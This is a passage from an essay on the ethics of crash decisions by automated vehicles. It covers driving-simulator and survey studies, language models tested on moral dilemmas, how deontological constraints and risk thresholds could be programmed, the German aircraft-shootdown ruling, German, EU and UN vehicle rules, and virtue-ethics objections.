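Inconsistency may also explain some of the conflicting results above. If haste makes people answer partly at random, it should move the rate of utilitarian answers towards 50 percent. That would fit both the fall from 69 to 48 percent in Suter and Hertwig's study and the rise from a low rate in Tinghög's footbridge case. It would not explain why haste also raised approval of pulling the switch in the standard trolley case from 59 to 66 percent, further from 50 percent.

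In a simulator study at the University of North Florida, Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025, *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*) varied how long drivers could see a danger coming. In the study, 31 students drove at about 35 miles an hour towards a bus and a truck in the oncoming lane, which appeared four, five or seven seconds ahead. When the student was two seconds away, the rear vehicle pulled out into the student's lane. The researchers counted a response as utilitarian if it spared the bus, which might be full of people.

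| Vehicles visible for | Truck pulls out | Bus pulls out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 65% | 23% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 84% | 65% | 74% |
| 7 seconds | 90% | 32% | 61% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that more time led to more utilitarian choices. That holds when the truck pulled out, but the average was lower at seven seconds than at five. Everyone had the same two seconds to react once the vehicle moved, so the extra time was also time to watch the traffic. Every student also met the six situations in the same order, so practice may have affected their choices in the later ones.

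The direction of the swerve may matter more than the time available. Students swerved right about twice as often as left. When the truck pulled out, swerving right spared the bus. When the bus pulled out, the researchers treated steering left, towards the truck, as the utilitarian choice. A habit of swerving away from oncoming traffic would produce much of the difference between the columns, even if students gave no thought to who was on board. The researchers had also switched off the brakes, which a real driver would probably try first.

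Wang and colleagues cite earlier simulator studies with mixed results. In one, 44 percent of drivers took the utilitarian option, although 69 percent chose it in a survey. In another, 57 percent of participants did nothing when they had about two seconds to react. But Quinlan and Cohen describe an experiment in which people were more likely to choose the utilitarian option when they thought the situation was real. Participants believed that five mice would get an electric shock unless they pressed a button to divert it to one mouse. Sixteen percent let the five take the shock, compared with 34 percent of those who only imagined the situation.

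### Cars that people approve of and cars that they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked people about the rule itself, without a driving task or a time limit. *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated version of their 2016 paper, describes six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. In one, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents wanted other people to own utilitarian cars, but preferred to buy a car that would protect its own passengers.

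This result depends partly on whose place people imagine themselves in. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019) reports that people became more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian when they took the passenger's point of view, and the passenger when they took the pedestrian's. In one experiment, participants given five seconds for each decision sacrificed the passenger more often than those given sixty. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* mentions a possible remedy, having people consider each case from both positions before they answer.

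People may also judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same act. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025), participants generally preferred to save more lives, but they found decisions less acceptable when an AI made them. They thought it more acceptable for a human driver to save two pedestrians than to save himself, but rated neither option as more acceptable when an AI made the choice.

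The largest survey is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million of these choices in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Visitors tended to spare more lives rather than fewer, people rather than animals, and the young rather than the old. These preferences were stronger in some countries than in others.

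A preference for saving more lives fits utilitarian aggregation, but several of the others do not. Visitors also favoured people of higher social status and people who were crossing legally, whereas a utilitarian total counts equal losses equally, whoever suffers them. (A utilitarian could favour the young because they have more years to lose.)

Critics have objected more to the method than to the arithmetic. Visitors to the website were self-selected and young men were heavily overrepresented, so even 40 million choices may not reflect what the public thinks. Each picture also showed exactly who would die, which no car can know. And the website didn't let people choose to treat both sides equally. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, 2020) added that option, and an overwhelming majority wanted cars to ignore gender, age and status. Much of the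 apparent preference for ranking people may therefore come from the questionnaire.

### Language models with the same dilemmas

Large language models are mostly too slow to choose a manoeuvre in an emergency, but people ask them for moral advice, and engineers could use them to draft rules or label training examples. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), Kazuhiro Takemoto and Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 52 models. The larger models' choices came fairly close to human preferences, though many models put too much weight on particular principles. Human preferences depend on much besides the number of deaths, so a model that closely matches them does not necessarily minimise total harm.

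In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that language models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to divert a trolley and when asked whether to leave it on course.

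It is less clear whether longer reasoning changes a model's choice. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Samway and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), classified the reasons that models gave in more than 600 trolley problems. Reasoning written before the answer appealed more to duties, while explanations written afterwards appealed more to consequences. An analogy with Greene's theory would suggest the reverse. However, this finding is about the models' reasons, and a model can give different reasons for the same choice.

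In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on age, drinking habits and number of dependants. They repeated the same 14 choices 60 times. People picked the less popular patient 17 percent of the time, while the models did so 0.2 to 6 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, did so in 4.4 percent of its answers, compared with 0.8 percent for the related DeepSeek-V3. A comparison of only two models is not enough to establish that reasoning caused the difference.

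The models also rarely chose to toss a coin when the researchers allowed it, although people often could not decide. Dickerson and colleagues worry that such firm answers hide reasonable disagreement. Their comparison is slightly unfair because it sets variation among many people against variation within one model, and one person who answered 60 times might be just as consistent. Still, a hospital that consulted a single model would get the same verdict almost every time.

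The models' choices also sometimes differed from people's. When two patients differed only in how many family members depended on them, most people favoured the one with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. A full utilitarian total would include the loss to the family. Dickerson and colleagues then trained models on a small number of human decisions, after which the models matched people better and expressed indecision more often. So their earlier answers partly reflected how developers had trained them.

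Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models could apply one moral theory consistently. They gave a model three versions of each scenario under the same theory, translated its answers into formal logic and checked each pair for contradictions. The contradiction rate varied widely between scenarios and theories, and reached 78 percent at worst.

This figure probably exaggerates the problem for current systems. The researchers used three small models, of 7 to about 20 billion parameters, and another language model helped with the translation into logic, which can introduce errors. Each version also raised a slightly different moral tension, so some differences between the answers may have been justified. Even so, a developer cannot make a model utilitarian just by telling it to be. By contrast, a planner that adds up harms with a fixed formula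 always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

### From what people choose to what a car should do

None of these experiments can show that a choice is morally right. If most drivers swerve to the right, engineers learn how drivers behave, but that gives them no reason to build the habit into a car. Sütfeld and colleagues propose that models of ethics for cars should aim to match human decisions made in the same context. Taken literally, this would give cars the same human inconsistency that Pipa saw as a reason to use algorithms.

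Greene argues that refusals to sacrifice one person deserve less trust if they come from automatic emotional reactions. The philosopher Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the brain data add nothing to this argument. Greene must first show that whatever triggers the reaction, such as having to push someone with one's own hands, is morally irrelevant, which brain scans cannot do. The evidence for Greene's theory is also weak, which is another reason to be cautious about his conclusion.

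The best argument for considering public opinion is political. A self-driving car endangers pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, and informed people disagree about which moral theory is correct. Those who write the rule therefore owe the people exposed to it a justification they could accept. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* makes a similar argument, and reports that choices made in virtual reality closely track how acceptable observers find them. For this purpose, considered opinions about a policy matter more than reflexes in a simulator, since the public has years to think about the rule. A majority can still approve of something unjust, such as sparing the rich first, so acceptance is only one condition a rule should meet.

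Utilitarians also have reason to care what people prefer, because a rule prevents harm only if people use the cars that follow it. Bonnefon and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, on a scale from 0 to 100. The median answer was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 human-driven cars cause 50 serious injuries a year, the same number of self-driving cars that favour their passengers cause 12, and the same number of utilitarian ones cause 10. If 60 percent of drivers would buy the car that favours passengers and only 30 percent the utilitarian one, the totals per 100,000 cars are

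0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 50 = 27.2 and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 50 = 38.

A utilitarian regulator should then allow cars that favour their passengers. The utilitarian car would be the better choice only if at least 57 percent of drivers bought it, so the regulator needs to know how many would. The 2015 surveys are a poor guide to that because respondents were judging cars that nobody could yet buy.

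## Rights, duties and the law on trading lives

A regulator may prevent the most injuries by allowing cars that favour their passengers, because more people will buy them. But if such a car hits a pedestrian to spare its passenger, the pedestrian can object that higher sales do not justify injuring her. Rights-based critics of utilitarian aggregation take this objection seriously because they hold that it matters how an injury comes about and who created the danger, which a total of expected harm leaves out.

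### Killing, letting die and using people

In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), Philippa Foot again argued that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. She imagined rescuers driving to save five people from the tide. In one case, they learn that one person elsewhere is in equal danger, and Foot thought they may drive on and let him drown. In another, a man is trapped on the narrow road ahead, and they can reach the five only by running him over. Foot thought they may not do this, even though one person would die and five would live, as in the first case. On her account, killing someone means starting a threat or keeping it going, while letting someone die means allowing an existing threat to run its course.

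This distinction is little help to the people around a car that is already out of control. In the earlier example of a car closing too fast on a cyclist, the car is itself the threat, whether it hits her or swerves into the oncoming motorist, so like Foot's tram driver, it should do the least injury it can.

The distinction matters more for a car that has nothing to do with the danger. Suppose an empty self-driving taxi could save five pedestrians from a runaway lorry by ramming the lorry onto the pavement, where it would kill one man. Utilitarian aggregation favours ramming the lorry, but Foot's principle forbids it.

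Thomson's bystander does something very similar when he diverts a trolley, and in 1985 Thomson thought this was permissible. He redirects an existing threat onto fewer people, and throwing a switch does not in itself violate anyone's rights. Someone who pushes a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley does violate the man's rights. The classic principle against this, from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is never to treat a person merely as a means.

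A common test of whether a plan uses someone as a means is whether it would still work if that person were not there. The plan to push the man off the footbridge would fail without him, but the bystander's plan to divert the trolley would go even better if the side track were empty. A car with failed brakes uses people as a means if it rams a small car to slow itself down, but not if it swerves into the oncoming lane, because the swerve would go better if the lane were empty. Read this way, Kant's principle does not protect the oncoming motorist either.

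Thomson described a case that challenges this explanation. Suppose the side track loops back to the main track, so that the trolley would still reach the five if the one man's body did not stop it. Diverting the trolley now uses him, yet she could not believe that a few extra metres of track made diverting it wrong.

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Judith Jarvis Thomson changed her mind about the original trolley case. She argued that a bystander who could turn the trolley onto himself could not decently turn it onto a stranger instead. If he would not give up his own life for the five, he may not make the stranger do so. For a car that must either hit a barrier or swerve into the oncoming lane, this is a reason to prefer the barrier, which endangers its own occupant.

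Robert Nozick proposed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are side constraints rather than part of the total to be maximised. Side constraints limit what each agent may do, whatever other agents are doing. He rejected a "utilitarianism of rights", which would aim to minimise the number of rights violations in the world, because it would allow people to violate one person's rights whenever this prevented more violations elsewhere. A car with that aim would run over one person to stop two other cars from running over two people, which a side constraint would forbid.

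Samuel Scheffler thought it paradoxical that, if rights violations are so terrible, it could be wrong to commit one to prevent several (*The Rejection of Consequentialism*, 1982). Frances Kamm replied that a right also expresses a person's status. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent two killings, everyone would be someone whom others may kill when the total outcome is good enough. Utilitarians answer that this status does little for the two people who die, and the argument tends to stall there.

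### Who created the danger?

Antti Kauppinen argued in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2021) that the debate about crashes had ignored liability to harm. People can become liable by voluntarily doing something that foreseeably creates a risky situation when they have a reasonable alternative, and they then have a weaker complaint if the harm falls on them. Kauppinen accepts that morality sometimes requires simply minimising harm. But he thinks that just choosing to use a self-driving vehicle typically makes a person liable to some degree, so, other things being equal, the car should shift risk from bystanders to its users.

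One way to program this is to weight the occupant's risk at a fraction w of everyone else's. In the cyclist example, braking then totals 0.18 + 0.01w and steering into the barrier totals 0.27w. The car should choose the barrier if w is below about 0.69, so even a moderate discount changes the decision. The Munich planner's responsibility term works similarly, but its designers intended it mainly for careless pedestrians and cyclists.

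The discount is easy to program but hard to apply fairly. A blind passenger may have no reasonable alternative to the car, and a child did not choose the trip. Someone who has given up driving for a safer automated car has reduced the danger to others. Kauppinen concludes that if vehicles cannot take such differences into account, there is a moral reason to restrict their use or not introduce them. This reason seems weak if the cars prevent many crashes, because a human driver cannot assess liability in an emergency either.

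### The difference between a ban and a price

Programmers can write a duty into a planner as a cost or as a constraint. Take the duty not to endanger anyone who would be safe if the car simply braked in its lane. Let v(a) be 1 if manoeuvre a breaks this duty and 0 if it does not. A program that treats the duty as a cost minimises

J(a) = R₁(a) + … + Rₙ(a) + λ × v(a)

where R₁ to Rₙ are the risks to each person and λ is a fixed penalty. A program that treats it as a constraint first deletes every manoeuvre with v(a) = 1, then picks the lowest total from those that remain.

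In the cyclist example, braking (option A) endangers the cyclist and the occupant but not the oncoming motorist. Swerving (option B) would give him a risk of 0.10, so the ban removes B before the program compares any totals. With the original numbers this changes nothing, because A had the lowest total anyway. The ban makes a difference if the cyclist is in greater danger:

| Chance of hitting the cyclist when braking | Total for A (brake) | Total for B (swerve) | Total for C (barrier) | Sum alone | Sum with the ban |
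|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.190 | 0.240 | 0.270 | A | A |
| 0.27 | 0.257 | 0.240 | 0.270 | B | A |
| 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.240 | 0.270 | B | C |

A penalty of 0.05 raises the total for B to 0.29, and the program makes the same choices as with the ban. But without the barrier, the program with the penalty swerves once the chance of hitting the cyclist passes about 31 percent. The program with the ban brakes even if it is certain to hit her, although braking then has an expected harm of 0.95 and swerving only 0.24. Nozick wanted constraints to hold even when breaking them would reduce total harm, but few people who knew the cyclist would find this result easy to accept.

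The ban also depends on the baseline. If the car is already in the oncoming lane because it is overtaking, braking there endangers the motorist too, so he counts as already at risk and the ban no longer protects him. A ban on endangering anybody would avoid this problem, but it would rule out every option when harm is unavoidable.

A ban on using people as a means is harder to program, because the software needs a model of what causes what. Under a test proposed by Lindner and colleagues, a fact is a means to a goal if the goal fails when that fact is removed from the effects of one or more actions in the plan. In their model of the trolley problem, the one man counts as +1 alive and −1 dead, and the five men together count as +5 or −5. Pulling the lever gives a total of 4 and doing nothing gives −4, so their utilitarian principle requires pulling it. Their do-no-harm principle forbids this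 because it causes a death. The principle of double effect allows it, because the five would still survive if the man's death were removed from the plan, which makes his death a side effect.

The test's result depends on how finely the programmer describes events. On the footbridge, the man's body stops the trolley, and his death adds nothing. If the program stores "man on the track" and "man dead" as separate facts, the five survive without the second fact, so his death again passes as a side effect. Foot discussed this problem in 1967, using potholers who can escape from a cave only by blowing up a fat man stuck in the exit. She thought it ridiculous for them to claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces and not to kill him. The label of −1 that Lindner and colleagues put on pushing would still rule it out, but then a human judgement decides the case instead of the causal test.

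### An agent that learns reasons

People can also correct a machine's duties as it learns. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) extends reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions earn rewards. Researchers often express morality through those rewards, which tends to make the program consequentialist. Dargasz instead put moral reasons in a separate module.

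The agent has to carry a package over a narrow bridge. People may fall into the water, where they will drown unless the agent rescues them, and the agent may push someone in by colliding with them on the bridge. Its moral module contains rules that turn facts into duties. Somebody in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and somebody on the bridge is a reason not to push. If the agent cannot fulfil both duties, a priority order decides which comes first. When the agent overlooks a reason, a "moral judge" points this out and the agent adds the missing rule. The judge could be a group of stakeholders, but in the prototype it was a simple program.

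The two duties have to be implemented differently. The ban on pushing can work as a shield, a filter that blocks forbidden moves before the agent can make them, just as the ban above removes option B. Rescue requires the agent to reach the drowning person, which a filter cannot make it do, so a neural network learns rescue as a task. In initial simulations, the agent learned its reasons from feedback and acted on them.

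These simulations show that the design can work in a small artificial world, but not that the agent learns the right priorities. Dargasz suggests that an agent could be reasoning soundly if it ranks rescue first and therefore pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Foot considered almost the same choice, in which a man is trapped on the road, and thought the rescuers must not run him over, though the agent's case is less stark because it may be able to rescue the person it pushed. A fixed priority order also leads to the same action whether one person is drowning or ten, unless someone adds a separate reason for each number. Dargasz discusses the neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a possible criticism of the design.

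### Every journey imposes a risk

Probability causes the most serious difficulty for constraints. Every drive imposes at least a small risk on somebody. The Bavarian research institute bidt gives the example of a car moving closer to a cyclist. An absolute ban on endangering people would therefore forbid driving.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) argues against the obvious solution, a threshold that forbids only acts whose chance of harming an innocent person exceeds some limit. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. He may be a murderer, or he may be an innocent person who has no idea what he is about to do. One may shoot a murderer in this situation, but an absolutist says one may never kill an innocent person.

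Suppose the threshold is a 5 percent chance that the skier is innocent, and two skiers on different slopes each threaten ten people. If each has a 4 percent chance of being innocent, the theory permits each shot on its own. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 percent, so the theory prohibits taking both shots.

This problem grows with the volume of traffic. A limit of one in 100,000 permits an overtaking manoeuvre with a one in a million chance of killing somebody, but after a million such manoeuvres the chance of at least one death is 63 percent. A programmer can also get round the limit by dividing an act into smaller acts. If the limit applies to the risk that a car adds in each 50-millisecond planning cycle, a three-second manoeuvre counts as 60 acts and may carry nearly 60 times the permitted risk.

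Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that constraints protect individuals. The second shot does not make the first skier any more likely to be innocent, so it gives him no new complaint. On this view, we should compare each person's risk with the threshold and never add different people's risks together. This removes the contradiction, since the two shots are permissible together if each is permissible alone. But it also permits a fleet to kill somebody almost every day, provided no single person's risk exceeds the threshold.

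The reply at least indicates that we should add up the risks to the same person. Suppose a cyclist should face at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of death from automated cars in a year, and 10,000 of them pass her in that time. Each pass may then carry a risk of at most about one in a billion. No single car has data on how many others will pass her, so a regulator has to work out the limit for all of them.

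Other defenders base the threshold on the stakes instead of the probability, accepting that a constraint may be broken when obeying it would be disastrous enough. Nozick left this possibility open. In code this resembles the finite penalty λ, which is outweighed once the difference in expected harm is large enough. The car is then not required to hit the cyclist however great the harm. But Larry Alexander objected in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any such threshold looks arbitrary. If it is acceptable to kill one person to save 1,000 people but not to save 999, a single additional person saved determines whether the killing is acceptable.

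A third reply relies on shared risk. Charles Fried argued in *An Anatomy of Values* (1970) that people who impose ordinary risks on one another in effect draw on a common pool. Sven Ove Hansson (2003) proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, which can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The reply explains why motorists may endanger each other a little. It works less well for a cyclist, who faces far more danger from cars than she creates, though she also benefits from ambulances and deliveries.

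Hansson's idea justifies ordinary traffic better than the other two, because it explains why a small risk is acceptable without treating people's losses as interchangeable. It does not settle whether a fair system may include a rule that cars swerve towards the smaller group. If nobody knows in advance which group they will be in, the rule reduces everyone's risk, and Harsanyi would call it fair for that reason. A rights theorist can reply that people who accept the risk of an accident have not agreed to let a machine pick them as the victim.

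### The hijacked aircraft

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered this kind of consent in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that somebody intended to use as a weapon against people on the ground. The court declared the provision void, holding that the state may not authorise the deliberate killing of innocent passengers and crew, even to save others.

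The government's side had a much stronger utilitarian case than most trolley problems provide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aircraft carries 100 people and will kill 1,000 on the ground if nobody intervenes. Shooting it down would save those 1,000, while the 100 on board, who would die either way, would lose no more than a few minutes of life.

The court refused to treat the passengers as "doomed anyway", because the constitution protects human life and dignity equally, however long a person has left to live. It called the idea that people consent to being shot down when they board an aircraft "an entirely preposterous fiction". It also rejected the suggestion that the passengers had become part of the weapon. The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but it may use only constitutional means.

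The judges also doubted that anyone could know enough in time. Associations of pilots and cabin crew told them that fighter pilots could see little of what was happening on board, and that the situation could change within seconds. The minister would have to decide under extreme time pressure and usually on suspicion. A faster computer would not help, because the information never reaches the people on the ground. But a utilitarian can account for this uncertainty by comparing expected deaths. If the passengers had a 20 percent chance of regaining control, waiting would still mean 880 expected deaths, against 100 from shooting the plane down. The ruling therefore rests mainly on human dignity.

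The court described the passengers as people "killed as a means to save others". This is doubtful by the test used above, because the plan would work equally well if the aircraft were empty. The court accepted that the state may shoot down an unmanned aircraft. Its stronger reason is that the state disregards the passengers' own claim to its protection when it decides unilaterally whether they will live.

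The court reached a different result for an aircraft with only attackers on board. It found that shooting the aircraft down would respect their dignity, because they were responsible for the danger and could end it at any time by giving up their plan. It still voided the whole provision, because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The judges left open how criminal law should treat someone who gave or carried out an order to shoot down an aircraft.

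The ruling limits what the state may authorise, and it concerns people whose deaths are almost certain. It does not set what a carmaker must program. A law requiring cars to drive into a bystander to save a larger group would face a similar objection, but a rule that spreads small risks among unknown people is harder to compare with shooting down an aircraft.

### German rules for automated cars

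In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving. Its chairman, Udo Di Fabio, was a former Constitutional Court judge. The commission put human life above animals and property, and required automated driving to do less harm overall than human driving. It said that decisions in true dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, depend too much on the actual situation for programmers to standardise them in an ethically unquestionable way.

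For unavoidable accidents, its ninth rule forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age or sex, and forbids offsetting victims against one another. However, it adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

These statements are hard to combine. One way is to let a car reduce the number of victims among people who are already in danger, but not let it divert the danger to somebody who is safe. This is close to the constraint in the cyclist example. A pedestrian on the pavement clearly counts as uninvolved, but it is unclear whether an oncoming motorist does, because he also helps create the risks of traffic. The commission acknowledged that its members did not fully agree on these questions.

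The driving statute of July 2021 turned only part of this into law. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, an autonomous vehicle must be able to obey traffic rules by itself and enter a state of minimal risk if it could continue only by breaking them. It must also have an accident-avoidance system (Library of Congress, 2021), which must aim to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If every alternative endangers human life, it may not weight people further by personal characteristics.

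The section does not ban offsetting victims or protect uninvolved people. A car that only counts people uses no personal characteristics, so the wording does not clearly rule out minimising the number of deaths. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) therefore refers to the "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas in the act. Supporters of minimising deaths can cite Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to take reasonable steps to protect life, while opponents can cite constitutional dignity.

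### European and global rules

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an expert group set up by the European Commission treated crash dilemmas as extreme cases of normal driving, whereas the German commission had looked for limits on what a car may do to a person. The group thought regulators might be unable to specify exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash, but that the car's behaviour could still be ethical if it resulted from how the car continuously distributes risk in ordinary traffic, with the aim of making roads safer and different kinds of road user more equal.

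The European Union adopted binding technical requirements for fully automated vehicles in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Like the German statute, they forbid weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. They also forbid prioritising the protection of people inside the vehicle over that of people outside, which rules out a planner that minimises only its own occupants' risk. Manufacturers remain free to count everyone equally, and perhaps to favour people outside.

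Under another provision of the 2022 regulation, manufacturers should consider the vulnerability of the road users involved. This is simple if vulnerability means that cyclists are more exposed than drivers. But age also affects how badly a crash injures someone, and age is a personal characteristic. A utilitarian who wanted the most accurate forecast of injury would use age, which the regulation seems to prohibit, at least when lives are at stake.

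The regulation also defines when a car must avoid a collision. At a relative speed of 50 kilometres an hour, a car whose passengers all wear seat belts must avoid a road user who cuts into its lane at least 1.41 seconds before they would collide, if the road user was visible for long enough beforehand. The 1.41 seconds includes 0.1 seconds to start braking. If a pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstruction, the car must cut its speed by at least 20 kilometres an hour before impact. When the car can no longer avoid a collision, it may switch to reducing the harm only if the manufacturer can show that this makes the occupants and other road users safer. The regulation gives the example of prioritising braking over other manoeuvres.

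None of this bans imposing risk. The regulation's indicative limit for new systems is one death per ten million hours of operation. At that rate, a million cars that each drive 1,000 hours a year would cause about 100 deaths annually. The limit applies to total deaths and does not determine how they should be distributed among passengers, cyclists and pedestrians.

The newest international rules also focus on overall safety. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The text, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of the parties do so.

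The law firm Shoosmiths explains in *UN automated driving regulation* that a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* add that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, than on pass-or-fail tests. Regulators also monitor the cars in use. The comparison with a good driver sets a standard for avoiding crashes but helps little in choosing between victims, because careful drivers also disagree about whom to spare.

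In May 2026, experts drafting the rules considered a proposal to include animals among "other road users", and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the decision. Most utilitarians would count an animal's pain in the total, whereas the German commission allowed harm to animals if this prevents injury to people.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* describes a proposal from the experts' discussion of reporting to stop listing a collision as an example of a failure to meet the requirements. The reason given is that some collisions are not the automated vehicle's fault and others, such as those with people who suddenly appear in its path, are unavoidable.

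China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on the same day as the UN notice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the person supposed to take over from a partly automated car doesn't, the car must manoeuvre into a state of minimal risk, and it must be able to change lanes to do so.

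## Character, practical judgement and responsibility

A law can require a car to count everyone equally, but the car must first detect who is there and what is happening to them. Virtue ethicists treat this kind of perception as central to morality. They criticise both aggregation and rule-following because each begins only after somebody has decided what to count or which rule applies.

### Seeing what matters

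The idea of practical wisdom (phronesis) comes from Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he observed that young people can excel at geometry but lack practical wisdom, because it deals with particular cases, which people learn about only from experience. He distinguished it from cleverness, the ability to find effective means to any goal, good or bad. By that standard a trajectory planner is merely clever, because it would find the most harmful path just as efficiently if somebody reversed the signs in its cost function.

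In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) describes virtue as a form of perception. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and needs no further reason to act. She must also notice when something else matters more, as when sparing one person's feelings would violate another's rights, so nobody can be fully kind without also being fair. McDowell concludes that the virtues are all aspects of one sensitivity to what situations require.

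According to McDowell, a courageous person who stays to face a danger does not weigh the risk to her life against the reason to stay. The risk is "silenced", meaning that in that situation it gives her no reason to leave. When reasons are summed, however, weaker ones still count, so enough bruises on the automated tram could outweigh the life of the man on the track. On McDowell's view, a decent person at the controls might not count the bruises at all.

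A programmer could imitate silencing by giving a bruise zero weight whenever a life is at stake, much as Voorhoeve's relevance test does. McDowell would answer that nobody can list in advance all the conditions under which a reason is silenced. He argues that however subtle a set of rules is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong even to its author.

McDowell defends this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2, writes the correct numbers up to 1000, and then continues with 1004 and 1008. Nothing the pupil wrote earlier ruled this out. McDowell thinks people continue in the same way, even in arithmetic, because they share feelings, interests and a sense of which things are alike. The example suggests that a person can judge consistently without following a rule she could state. But it does not show that morality has no adequate rules, since "add 2" is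 an adequate rule. That claim rests mainly on the common experience that moral rules have exceptions.

In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse proposed that an action is right if and only if a virtuous person acting in character would do it in the circumstances. She added that even the right choice in a dilemma can leave a remainder, such as distress or a duty to apologise. In the cyclist example, the lower total harm explains why the car should brake, but not what anyone owes the cyclist if the car hits her.

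### Integrity and regret

Bernard Williams thought adding up outcomes also ignores who is acting. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he imagined a traveller called Jim who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots the twentieth. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, but objected that utilitarianism makes the answer obvious. Utilitarianism treats people as equally responsible for what they do and what they fail to prevent, so a stranger's murderous plan can dictate what Jim must do. Williams called this an attack on integrity, by which he meant a person's ability to act from his deepest commitments.

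Bernard Williams objected that utilitarianism can require people to act against their deepest commitments. A car has no commitments, so the objection applies more directly to its programmer than to programming the car to add up harms. In one of Williams's examples, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it, so a utilitarian would tell him to accept. An engineer who objects to writing rules for choosing victims could face the same argument.

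Williams's essay *Moral Luck* (1976) describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Onlookers regret the death too, but the driver regrets having caused it and may want to make amends. Williams called this agent-regret. People will try to comfort the driver, yet they would think something was wrong with him if he moved on too easily. A utilitarian total cannot include what is distinctive about his regret, because one child has died from either the driver's position or an onlooker's.

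Utilitarians can welcome agent-regret if it makes people drive more carefully. That explains why the feeling is useful, but the driver is thinking about the child, not about his future driving.

### Does character act faster than calculation?

Aristotle thought that people show their courage more clearly in sudden danger than in danger they can foresee. They can prepare for foreseen danger by reasoning, but when danger is sudden they have to act from the character they already have. This idea seems to fit a machine with only milliseconds to respond, since a trained neural network has done most of its computing in advance.

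But engineers could also train a network to copy the choices with the least expected harm, and it would answer just as quickly. Railton's habit of helping at once works the same way. Speed is therefore a reason to prefer trained responses to fresh calculation, whichever moral theory guided the training. Virtue can also be slow, and McDowell accepts that seeing a situation correctly can take effort and sometimes persuasion.

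The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people develop reliable intuitions only in fairly regular environments, with long practice and clear feedback. Routine driving meets these conditions, but true dilemmas are too rare to provide much practice, and after a crash nobody can be sure what would have happened if the car had swerved. A simulator can supply the practice, but that leaves Roff's problem of deciding which answers to reward.

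### Agents that learn courage

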